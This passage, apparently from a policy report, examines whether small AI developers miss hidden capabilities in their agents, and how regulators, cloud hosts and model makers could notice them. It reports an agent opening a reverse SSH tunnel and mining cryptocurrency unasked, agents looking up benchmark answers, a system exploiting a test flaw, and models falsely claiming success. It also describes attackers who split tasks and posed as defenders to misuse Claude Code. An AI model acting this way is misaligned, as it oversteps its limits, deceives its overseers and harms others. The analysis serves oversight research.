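Ndzomga proposes saving money by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and still ranks roughly nine out of ten pairs of agents correctly. The method would help a startup choose between two agents, but it would do much less for a developer looking for unexpected abilities, because it drops the hardest tasks, where such abilities would be most obvious. It also predicts actual scores much less well for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, such as a hobbyist's home-made agent.

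Labour used to be as big an obstacle as money. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before HAL published its software, which reduced the work to hours. But Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds can still fail without anyone noticing, which makes an agent look worse than it is, and that some companies replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling customers. They had already paid for the runs when they discovered that one of their own scaffolds had been leaking answers.

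*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that outsiders found three more errors in HAL, and that its maintainers reproduced them and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks. Errors like these are easy to miss because the wrong number looks ordinary. For example, a program that counts the same call twice still produces a believable price. HAL's team published its logs, so other specialists could check them, but a hobbyist who tests an agent at home and tells nobody doesn't get that help.

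### Free software and withheld tests

The $790 HAL evaluation also doesn't cover hacking or weapons. It tests programming, websites, science and customer service, and its team left cybersecurity for later. A developer worried about danger needs other tests, only some of which are public.

The software for running evaluations is free, though users still have to pay for the model or run it themselves. AISI's *Inspect*, which the institute uses for many of its own evaluations, divides a test into a dataset of tasks and answers, a "solver" that runs the model or agent, and a "scorer" that marks the output. It can confine the agent's code to a sandbox, which meets much of the need for a safe environment. AISI provides more than 200 ready-made tests and has published a guide to its working methods. Starace used Inspect to run a controlled comparison of scaffolds alone. For the startup with the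 code-repair agent, a first look at hacking ability would probably take an engineer a day or two and cost a modest sum in tokens, since there are many public collections of hacking puzzles.

In biology, free tests are less informative. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models had already reached or passed expert scores on most public benchmarks. They argue that a low score would be reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out so much of the practical work. The more demanding tests belong to AI labs, which publish few details about them. Anthropic, for example, measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon but did not release the marking scheme.

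There are good reasons to keep such material from the public, since a detailed list of what a model must know to help make a weapon could help someone make one. But this secrecy leaves small developers dependent on what the model's maker chooses to tell them. Of the eight companies that Ho and Berg examined, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they tested for biological risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek make some of the open-weight models that small developers use most. Government institutes have since tested several Chinese models for hacking ability, which helps somewhat, but a startup that retrains one of those models cannot repeat those tests on its own version.

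### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough survey of agents, describes 30 prominent agents as they were at the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four, all from companies that train their own frontier models, had a safety report on the agent itself and not just on the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google.

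Developers who build on somebody else's model often rely on its maker's tests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". Relying on those tests is reasonable for a question such as whether the system has the knowledge to make a nerve agent, because a scaffold adds little such knowledge. It works badly for questions about what an agent will do with tools and memory, as ClawsBench showed when a page of instructions made agents both useful and harmful.

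The Index cannot settle whether small developers test their systems, because it includes hardly any small developers and relies on public information. To be included, an agent needed a large audience, a developer worth at least a billion dollars or a developer with an established role in the industry. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they could not find a test and "none" when they had confirmed there wasn't one. They asked every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. Some of the other companies must have done tests that they did not publish.

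Evidence closer to small developers comes from Hugging Face, the website where people share open-weight models. Each model can have a model card, a page describing the model's purpose, how its developer tested it and what might go wrong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had a card, and that half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and found that information such as limitations, safety risks and intended uses was sparse or missing.

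Popular models have better cards, but those cards often give little evidence of safety testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models and found safety information for 75.2% of them. Much of it was warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of a test. Within this group, the amount of safety information in a card depended mainly on who had made the model and hardly at all on the number of downloads. Two smaller studies had similar results. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a section on intended uses, limitations or risks in 12 of 18 popular cards, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers often mention safety evaluation but rarely describe it in depth.

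These figures are weak evidence of how many people test their models. A hobbyist who has spent a weekend trying to make a model misbehave has little reason to write a report, and many uploads are only compressed copies of someone else's model. The figures may also overcount testing, since anyone can paste a warning into a model card without running the model. The studies do show that someone who downloads a model from a small developer usually learns very little about what it can do and would have to test it from scratch.

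Startups can test thoroughly when they have the money. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and includes tests by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular. But Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to train Beam, so it isn't a small developer in the relevant sense. The safety figure in the report's summary, that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, also measures only how the model tends to respond, not what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

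Small developers probably don't test for unexpected abilities often, but the best support for this claim comes from their incentives rather than their documentation. A restaurant-booking startup earns nothing by finding out whether its agent can hack, and it would have to pay for the testing.

### What ordinary use finds and misses

Some amateurs have built systems with superhuman ability and known it. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, the programmer Luu describes making a program that plays the board game Azul, with no previous knowledge of AI and with help from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The program took about five hours of Luu's time to reach a superhuman level and about twenty to become what appeared to be the strongest Azul program at the time. Luu could tell how strong it was from its scores against opponents. Scores also showed Luu that a program someone else later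 built in less time was stronger.

Few other skills have a scoreboard, and developers mostly test an agent on the tasks they built it for. The owner of a code-repair agent may watch it fix hundreds of bugs without asking it to exploit one. Steinberger learned that his agent could handle voice messages only because he sent it one, forgetting that he hadn't built the feature.

A failed attempt can mislead a developer for longer than no attempt at all. A developer who sees an agent fail at a difficult task may stop asking for it, and still believe it is out of reach after switching to a better model. Luu found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could not implement a technique from a research paper, and would report success after writing something that only resembled it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 apparently understand board-game programs much better, according to the builder of the stronger program.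 A hobbyist who gave up with GPT-5.2 and never tried again would now have the wrong idea of what agents can do.

In ordinary use, people also see an agent's results but not how it got them. When Kapoor and colleagues went through their logs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face to look up the answers. The agents' answers looked like good work. Developers can read logs too, but long runs produce far more text than anyone wants to read. Luu thinks the gap between what models can build and what they can check without close guidance has been growing, so a developer who delegates the checking to the agent may fall further behind with each release.

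### When the warning comes from outside

Developers sometimes learn what their system is doing from an alarm, before they have thought to test for it. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from a research team connected with Alibaba, describes such a case during the training of ROME, an agent model with 30 billion parameters. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like probing of the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server.

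The violations recurred at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with the agent running code. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer reach in. It had also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for any of this, and its training tasks did not require it.

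The steps would have been easy for a good coding model, so the episode is better evidence of what the agent tended to do and was permitted to do than of hidden capability. The account also comes only from the team. Still, the episode is a clear example of developers who measured an agent's progress continuously, saw no sign of trouble in its training scores, and learned what it was doing from someone else's equipment.

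ROME's developers were lucky to work where a security department watched the network. A person who runs an agent on a laptop has no such department. The nearest equivalent may be a bill from the model's provider that is ten times the usual amount, or an angry message from a stranger whose website the agent has been visiting. These warnings come only when the agent's actions use up money or intrude on someone else's property, so they can't reveal an ability that the agent hasn't used.

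### Claims that did not hold up

Developers can also overestimate what they have built. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the small AI company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open-weight model in the world. He had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to look for errors in its own reasoning, using training data from a startup called Glaive. Within days, independent testers found that the published weights performed no better than the original Llama, and worse in some tests, and Shumer apologized. Glaive's founder later investigated, blamed part of the difference on a bug in the testing code, and published a corrected score on a mathematics benchmark that was about nine points lower than the announced one.

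People without technical training can be much more mistaken about what they have built. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about numbers. As The New York Times later reported, he became convinced that he and the chatbot had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked it more than fifty times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real.

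By the end of 2026, a claim to have made a major mathematical discovery with AI is no longer absurd. Physical Superintelligence made such a discovery and could be sure of it because the proof checker Lean had accepted it. Brooks checked his idea only by asking the system that had produced it. A small developer's confidence is about as justified as the check behind it, and asking the same model for a second opinion is almost useless as a check.

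Experienced programmers misjudge AI tools too, even ones they use every day. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though the plausible range was wide, from 2% to 39%.

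In a follow-up with newer tools, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR considered these numbers unreliable because many programmers had refused to do certain tasks without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the real benefit was likely greater. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to the present. The error in self-assessment is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on people rather than on the models, and the programmers' hours of direct experience on every task did not correct it.

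The trial measured how useful a tool was to a person, not what a system can do. But it weakens the idea that an agent's owner will learn how good it is by working with it for long enough.

### Overrating and underrating the same system

Even if developers tend to overrate their systems, they can still miss some capabilities, because the real capability, *C*, and the level the developer believes in, *D*, have separate values for every skill. A developer can overestimate how well a system writes fast programs (*D* > *C*) while underestimating how well it breaks into computers (*D* < *C*).

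Sakana AI, the Tokyo startup that had merged models to do mathematics in Japanese, made both mistakes with a single system. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana announced that some were 10 to 100 times faster than standard programs. People outside the company found that one of the most impressive was really about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some programs pass without doing all of the work.

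Sakana had overrated the system's ability to write fast code and underrated its ability to get around a test. Getting around the test did not require anything like a plan, because a process that generates thousands of programs and keeps the best-scoring ones will keep any that exploit a flaw in the test. Still, the developers did not know the system could do this. Their enthusiasm for the results probably made it harder to discover, since a speed-up of 100 times should have made them suspicious of the test.

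People usually exaggerate the abilities they are selling or hoping for. A developer who thinks an agent is better at its job than it is will tend to give it more access and watch it less, so any ability the developer has not noticed could cause more harm. Overrating a dangerous ability is less common and can make a developer more careful. For example, a hobbyist who wrongly thinks an agent is a brilliant hacker may keep it off the network.

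Exaggerated claims also affect how outsiders judge a project. Luu describes pgrust, the programmer Michael Malis's project to rewrite the database Postgres in another programming language using AI. Its testing has been careful enough to uncover several bugs in Postgres itself. Luu admits to taking it seriously only because of knowing Malis, and says it would otherwise have looked like another worthless AI-written project. Readers on discussion sites mostly dismiss it as one. Because so many claims are inflated, an outsider who ignores an unknown developer's announcement will usually be right, but will miss the rare system that really is remarkable.

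## Who else would notice: model makers, hosts and regulators

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody else soon catches what a small developer misses. Those who might catch it include the company that made the underlying model, the companies that rent out computers and store code, users, researchers and governments. Each sees a different part of a system. They may also learn that a model can do something without learning that a particular startup's agent can do it, and the startup may never hear what they found.

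### What the model's maker can see

A maker that sells access through an API receives the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the model's commands and their results, because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step. The maker does not see the scaffold's code, what the scaffold does with an answer, or any file that never enters a prompt. If a scaffold sends the planning to one company's model and the programming to another's, each company sees only part of the work.

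Model makers mostly search this traffic for misuse rather than for what a system is able to do. Their automatic filters look for conversations that resemble work on a weapon or an attack on a network. If an agent built to book restaurants could also break into computers, its traffic would contain nothing suspicious until it tried to.

Monitoring has detected outside scaffolds in use. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using a complex scaffold it had built around Claude Code to break into organizations. The group had divided its attacks into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time, and had told the model that it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. The case is good evidence that a maker can detect harmful use of its model through somebody else's software. But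 these attackers knew exactly what they had built and were already using it, so the case is no evidence that a maker can detect an ability nobody has used.

A model's maker cannot see how downloaded copies are used. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Z.ai, for example, cannot tell how many people have retrained GLM-5.3, or what data they used, except from what those people choose to publish.

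### Cloud companies and code hosts

Small developers who don't own a suitable computer rent one, so a cloud company might notice what the developer cannot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses three ways a cloud company could monitor its customers: verify who they are, as banks do; scan their activity for signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen; or watch for unusual amounts of computation, without reading anything.

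Each has a serious weakness. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy law, and a host learns nothing about an agent from a customer's name. Scanning content is easiest when the cloud company runs the model, because it can then keep logs and open them only when a precise filter flags something. Customers who rent the bare hardware and run a downloaded model on it are much harder to monitor. Monitoring them might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

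Monitoring for unusual computation can catch dangerous work only if that work uses an unusual amount. Goemans and colleagues say it is uncertain whether it does, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it often doesn't. No cloud company would have noticed AISLE's weekend of scanning, which cost less than $100, or the $24 of chip time behind the Princeton group's hacking agent. Goemans and colleagues think the monitoring methods are most promising in combination. For example, a spike in computation and an alarm from a content filter might together justify checking the logs, unless the customer has a known and legitimate reason for the work.

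Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught the agent ROME, and no one at the company needed to know that an AI agent was involved. Ordinary security tools like this may be the most useful detectors available now, though they can detect only what an agent actually does.

Code hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can scan files for known malware, but they can learn little about a scaffold's ability from its code, because that ability depends mostly on the model. To learn how fine-tuning had changed a model's abilities, the host would have to run the model on suitable tasks. Many hobbyists also never upload anything, and no host is involved when an agent runs a downloaded model on a laptop.

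### Users and researchers

Outsiders quickly corrected the exaggerated claims about Reflection 70B and Sakana AI's graphics code because the developers had published them and somebody wanted to check them. When developers don't notice a capability, they publish no claim about it, so outsiders have no reason to look for it.

Researchers are much more likely to find an ability that many systems share than a rare one. Only one group has to discover that a text log improves a model, which may happen quickly, and then anyone can read about it. But a hobbyist whose assistant keeps a similar log would still have to find the paper and recognize that it applied to the assistant.

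If a company trains a model on data that nobody else has, outsiders can't discover the abilities unique to that model by experimenting with the public version. Conference organizers prompted the discovery at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals by chance.

### The argument about non-model gains

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, write about what they call model-level governance. This means choosing safeguards according to what a model can do, usually as measured before release. AI laboratories' own policies and most laws on advanced AI take this approach, which assumes that a model's abilities come mainly from the computation and data used to train it. Goemans and colleagues argue that a growing share comes from elsewhere, and they name three kinds of "non-model gain".

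*Inference gain* comes from letting a model use more computation when it runs. One technique, which repeatedly combines a model's attempted answers into better ones, raised a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Systems gain* comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw in real software. *Asset gain* comes from something the model's maker did not have when testing the model, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or special equipment.

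Small developers can easily obtain inference and systems gains. The paper's examples of asset gain mostly involve governments, but a biotechnology startup's own laboratory results are a similar, if less dramatic, asset. The model's maker could not have included those results in its tests.

The paper also lists three sources of change that may matter more later. Putting a model in control of a robot would give the model physical abilities. A model that kept learning after release might drift from the behaviour its maker had tested. Many interacting agents might together do things that no single agent could.

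On this account, testing before release becomes less informative because people can keep improving a model afterward. Improving a model costs very little compared with training it, so far more people can try. The recipe for a good scaffold spreads freely once somebody publishes it, even if the model stays on its maker's servers. Better models also make more complicated scaffolds workable, so the maker has more combinations to anticipate. As a result, the maker's measurement *M* falls further below the real capability *C* after release, although the model itself has not changed.

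The scaffold experiments described earlier support some of this, but their results conflict on whether better models gain more from elaborate software. The paper's claim that makers can't foresee every use is better supported than its suggestion that the gains will keep growing.

Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level testing but, like AISI, fit it to the resources of particular actors. They also recommend that makers watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, Reddit and research papers for new techniques, retest released models when new techniques appear, and try to forecast the gains. Forecasting is easier for inference, where performance tends to rise predictably with computation, than for scaffolds.

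Beyond the model, the paper considers placing responsibility on the companies that build powerful systems on it, and examining a company's internal rules and incentives. It also considers limiting what agents may do without supervision, giving agents identities so that people can trace their actions, and monitoring through cloud companies. Since all of these can fail, it recommends making society harder to damage. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders, which helps even if nobody knew that an AI system could design a pathogen.

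The paper answers two objections. The first is that the underlying model still sets the limit, and that nearly all the impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. The paper largely accepts this but replies that when more people can reach a given level of ability, more people can do harm with it, even if the highest level stays the same. That reply is reasonable, but it addresses the spread of a known level of ability rather than systems that surpass their makers' tests. The second objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable and would spread effort thin. The paper admits that many of the obstacles are real and some may be insurmountable, but it argues for studying the alternatives now because it would be worse to start after pre-release testing had visibly failed.

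The paper also concedes that most systems built on frontier models "do not advance the capability frontier in a meaningful way". They use standard tools and prompts, which don't change how dangerous the model is. Most hobbyists' agents belong in this group, so a model maker that has tested its model competently has in effect tested them too. The concern is a small subset of systems, and the paper calls finding their builders among so many a challenging task.

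Nine of the eleven authors work for a company that makes frontier models, and that company would benefit if responsibility moved from model makers to the firms that build on their models. However, the paper says makers should keep assessing their models' risks with standard scaffolds and should help system builders by publishing detailed accounts of what their tests covered.

### What the law requires of a three-person startup

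If three people build a new scaffold on a rented model and sell the resulting agent, the main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States do not require them to find out what else it can do.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider of such a model must evaluate it. Under guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, says that regulators judge this case by case, but generally presume such a change if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional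 circumstances. Even then, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), their duties cover only the modification.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original training took. If the original model carries systemic risk, they can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the limit instead, according to Slaughter and May, another law firm. At the price used earlier, that would cost about $2.2 million. The Princeton group's chip time comes to at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the limit, yet it was enough to improve the hacking agent considerably. Computation is a poor guide to what a small team adds to a model, though it is a fair guide to what the model gains from its original training. Regulators could still decide that a change that took little computation was significant, but somebody would have to notice it first.

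A scaffold involves no training, so the threshold for modifiers never applies to it. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, the guidelines leave the maker with its duties for the model and give the firm that builds it into a product the duties for an AI *system*. The system duties depend on what the product is for. The Act requires risk management and testing against the system's purpose for an agent that screens job applicants, because that use is high-risk, while a coding agent generally isn't in a high-risk category. The firm behind either agent doesn't have to check whether the agent could plan an attack on a power station.

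California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. Because the law counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶, there is some doubt about whether it covers a startup that retrains an open model already above that figure, but such a startup would still not have to produce a risk assessment. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, and that act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

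The US federal framework instead covers models based on their hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether their model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence.

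In principle, a threshold based on ability could catch a startup's retrained model that a threshold based on computation would miss. But the startup cannot run a classified test, and it has no reason to volunteer a model it thinks is ordinary. The danger threshold *T* is also secret, so a developer could measure *C* correctly and still not know whether it had passed *T*. The order also mentions models but not scaffolds. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that it was unclear even which models the framework covered, because the administration had not published it.

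| Rule | Who has to assess capabilities or risks | Duty to test for a startup with a new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, including those who retrain one with over a third of its original computation | none for general capabilities; testing for the product's purpose in high-risk uses |
| California's SB 53 | developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | none |
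| New York's RAISE Act | much the same, from January 2027 | none |
| US federal framework | nobody by the order's terms; developers volunteer | none |

The newest American commitments also concern the largest companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pledge on independent audits and internal controls, described in a headline as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. No date is set for the auditors to finish. If the audits improve the makers' tests, small developers will also benefit, because they depend on those tests.

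Congress is also discussing three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three target makers of advanced models.

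A 2025 Senate bill would create a federal testing programme that also covers people who substantially modify advanced AI systems or release them openly, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would make it a reportable incident when a system hides its true capabilities. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that any attempt to regulate open weights in the United States may face obstacles in court, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to do so.

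### A ban that turns on traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it would cover hobbyists and three-person startups. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy a superintelligent system, including one that could easily be modified to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A person could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty".

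The bill's central prohibition has no threshold for computation or revenue. The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

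Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. The objection seems right about the bill's wording, which sets no minimum for how much a system must automate. Karpathy's autoresearch automates AI research in a small way. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors may intend something narrower than they wrote.

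The sponsors argue that waiting for harm is reckless when the industry's leaders admit they may be losing control. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own safety rules according to its tolerance for risk. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, replies that a ban would mean giving up medical advances, scientific research and lower costs.

A ban on AI systems with certain traits could discourage amateur developers from testing for those traits. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a known risk. A hobbyist who never wondered whether an agent could help design a weapon might therefore have a defence, while one who tested the agent, found that it could and kept it would have none. Legislators could remove this deterrent to testing by protecting developers who promptly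 report what they find.

### Whether small developers should have to test

The first argument against a general duty is that, judging by OpenClaw's popularity, any regulator would face far more developers than it could inspect. Nearly all of them would be testing systems with no capabilities beyond those the model's maker has already measured. Goemans and colleagues doubt that imposing frontier safety practices on such firms, beyond what existing law requires, would be feasible or useful. They also warn that licensing favours established companies over newcomers and that organizational rules can become box-ticking. A hobbyist who had to file a report would most likely paste in a standard paragraph.

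The case for a duty is that a single miss could be extremely harmful, and the developer is sometimes the only person able to prevent it. The model maker cannot test a scaffold it has never seen or a model that somebody retrained at home. Goemans and colleagues accept that in the rare case where a system is much more capable than its underlying model, the system's builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility.

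Whether the duty is worth its cost depends heavily on whom it covers, as a rough calculation shows. A test is worth its cost *c* if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a system has a dangerous ability its developer has missed, *q* is the chance that the test finds it, and *H* is the average harm that finding it would prevent. Suppose that a basic test costs $2,000 in labour and tokens and finds half of such abilities. *H* must then exceed $400 million if one system in 100,000 has such an ability, but only $4 million if the duty is limited to fields where one in 1,000 does. These values of *p* are invented for illustration, but the required harm is inversely proportional to *p* whatever the true figures are.

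This favours duties limited to particular fields, such as software that designs molecules or agents that look for security flaws. But companies that sell hacking agents already measure how well those agents hack, so a duty confined to them would mostly reveal what they already know. A duty would do more good in neighbouring fields, where developers work close to a danger without thinking about it, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did. A regulator could require written answers to a few questions about misuse for much less than $2,000 a firm, and require a test only where the answers gave cause for concern.

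Liability law can also place the burden on developers. Goemans and colleagues note that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law often already make a system's builders responsible for it. These laws don't require inspectors or a list of developers, and a startup that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test. But a three-person company can lose only what it owns, so its founders stand to lose no more from a $400 million harm than from a $1 million one. That gives them too little reason to guard against very large accidents. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask what the agent can do.

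## Estimating how often it happens

Whether small developers should have to test their systems depends on how often they miss a capability. A rough estimate requires the chance that a single project has an undetected capability and the number of projects. Both numbers are very uncertain, and they are hard to combine because so many projects run on the same few models.

### The chance for one project

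Let *p* be the chance that one project has an undetected capability of a stated kind. The kind matters because *p* may be large for a small convenience, such as handling a voice message, and is presumably tiny for taking over a corporate network without human help. Under the numbered argument, *p* is the product of four chances, each of which assumes the earlier conditions hold. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

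| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The underlying model has the ability, beyond what its maker measured | 5% |
| *b* | The project's scaffold, budget or retraining brings it out | 1 in 2,500 |
| *c* | The developer misses it, both in tests and in ordinary use | 2 in 3 |
| *d* | Nobody else tells the developer | 3 in 4 |

The product *a* × *b* × *c* × *d* is 1 in 100,000.

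The value of *c* is the share who skip testing among small developers whose project has brought the ability out, not among all small developers. These developers may be unusually careful, as Symbolica and the Duke group were. If only one in ten of them missed the ability, *p* would fall to about 1 in 670,000.

If *p* is a serious underestimate, the error is most likely in *a* and *b*. If no developer ever noticed anything and no outsider ever helped, *c* and *d* would both be 1, and *p* would only double. But *a* × *b* could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because no experiment has compared small teams' results with makers' internal results.

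### The chance of at least one case

If *N* projects are independent, the chance that none of them has such a capability is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 100,000 projects, this comes to about 63% if *p* is 1 in 100,000 and about 1% if *p* is 1 in 10 million. These figures are also illustrations.

The expected number of cases is *Np*, which is 1 in the first example and 0.01 in the second. When *Np* is small, the chance of at least one case is about *Np*, so a tenfold error in *N* or *p* makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. When *Np* is well above 1, at least one case is almost certain. People who say that some amateur must have built such a system are assuming a large *Np*, usually without giving a value for *p*.

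### Counting the projects

Published counts differ enormously because they include different things. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined a sample of 157 popular open-source agents on GitHub, all with at least 100 stars and some way for the model to act, such as running commands or editing files. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) collected 1,575 agent projects. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index of more than 5 million "AI-related" projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, though many of those are presumably not agents.

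Retrained models are easier to count because developers share them on Hugging Face. TheCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports that the site had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, and that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 downloads. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's figures cover only its own site, so they leave out private use and models shared elsewhere.

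Derivatives also include copies that have only been compressed, which are unlikely to have new abilities. Unsloth, which publishes many such copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives. Downloads give a better idea of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned on examples, 16% to models with further training on general text, and 4% to copies compressed by quantization.

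The table shows how much the choice of count matters if *p* is 1 in 100,000 and the projects are independent.

| What is counted | Number | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent projects collected for one study | 1,575 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 | 1.5 | 78% |
| All public models on Hugging Face | 2.96 million | 30 | nearly 100% |
| AI-related projects on GitHub | 5 million | 50 | nearly 100% |

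The last two rows are misleading because *p* would not stay the same. A count of 5 million includes abandoned exercises and ordinary machine learning code, which lower the average *p*. On the other hand, none of these counts include agents that people run privately on their laptops.

Figures for the use of agents are weak evidence of how many agents people have built. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents drafted more than 40% of the changes proposed to projects on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub calls this a minimum because it can't detect every agent. But a single widely used agent can account for millions of those changes.

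### Projects that share a model

The formula treats projects as independent, but the outcomes of projects that use the same model are linked. If the model has a hidden ability, each project has a chance of bringing it out, and otherwise none does.

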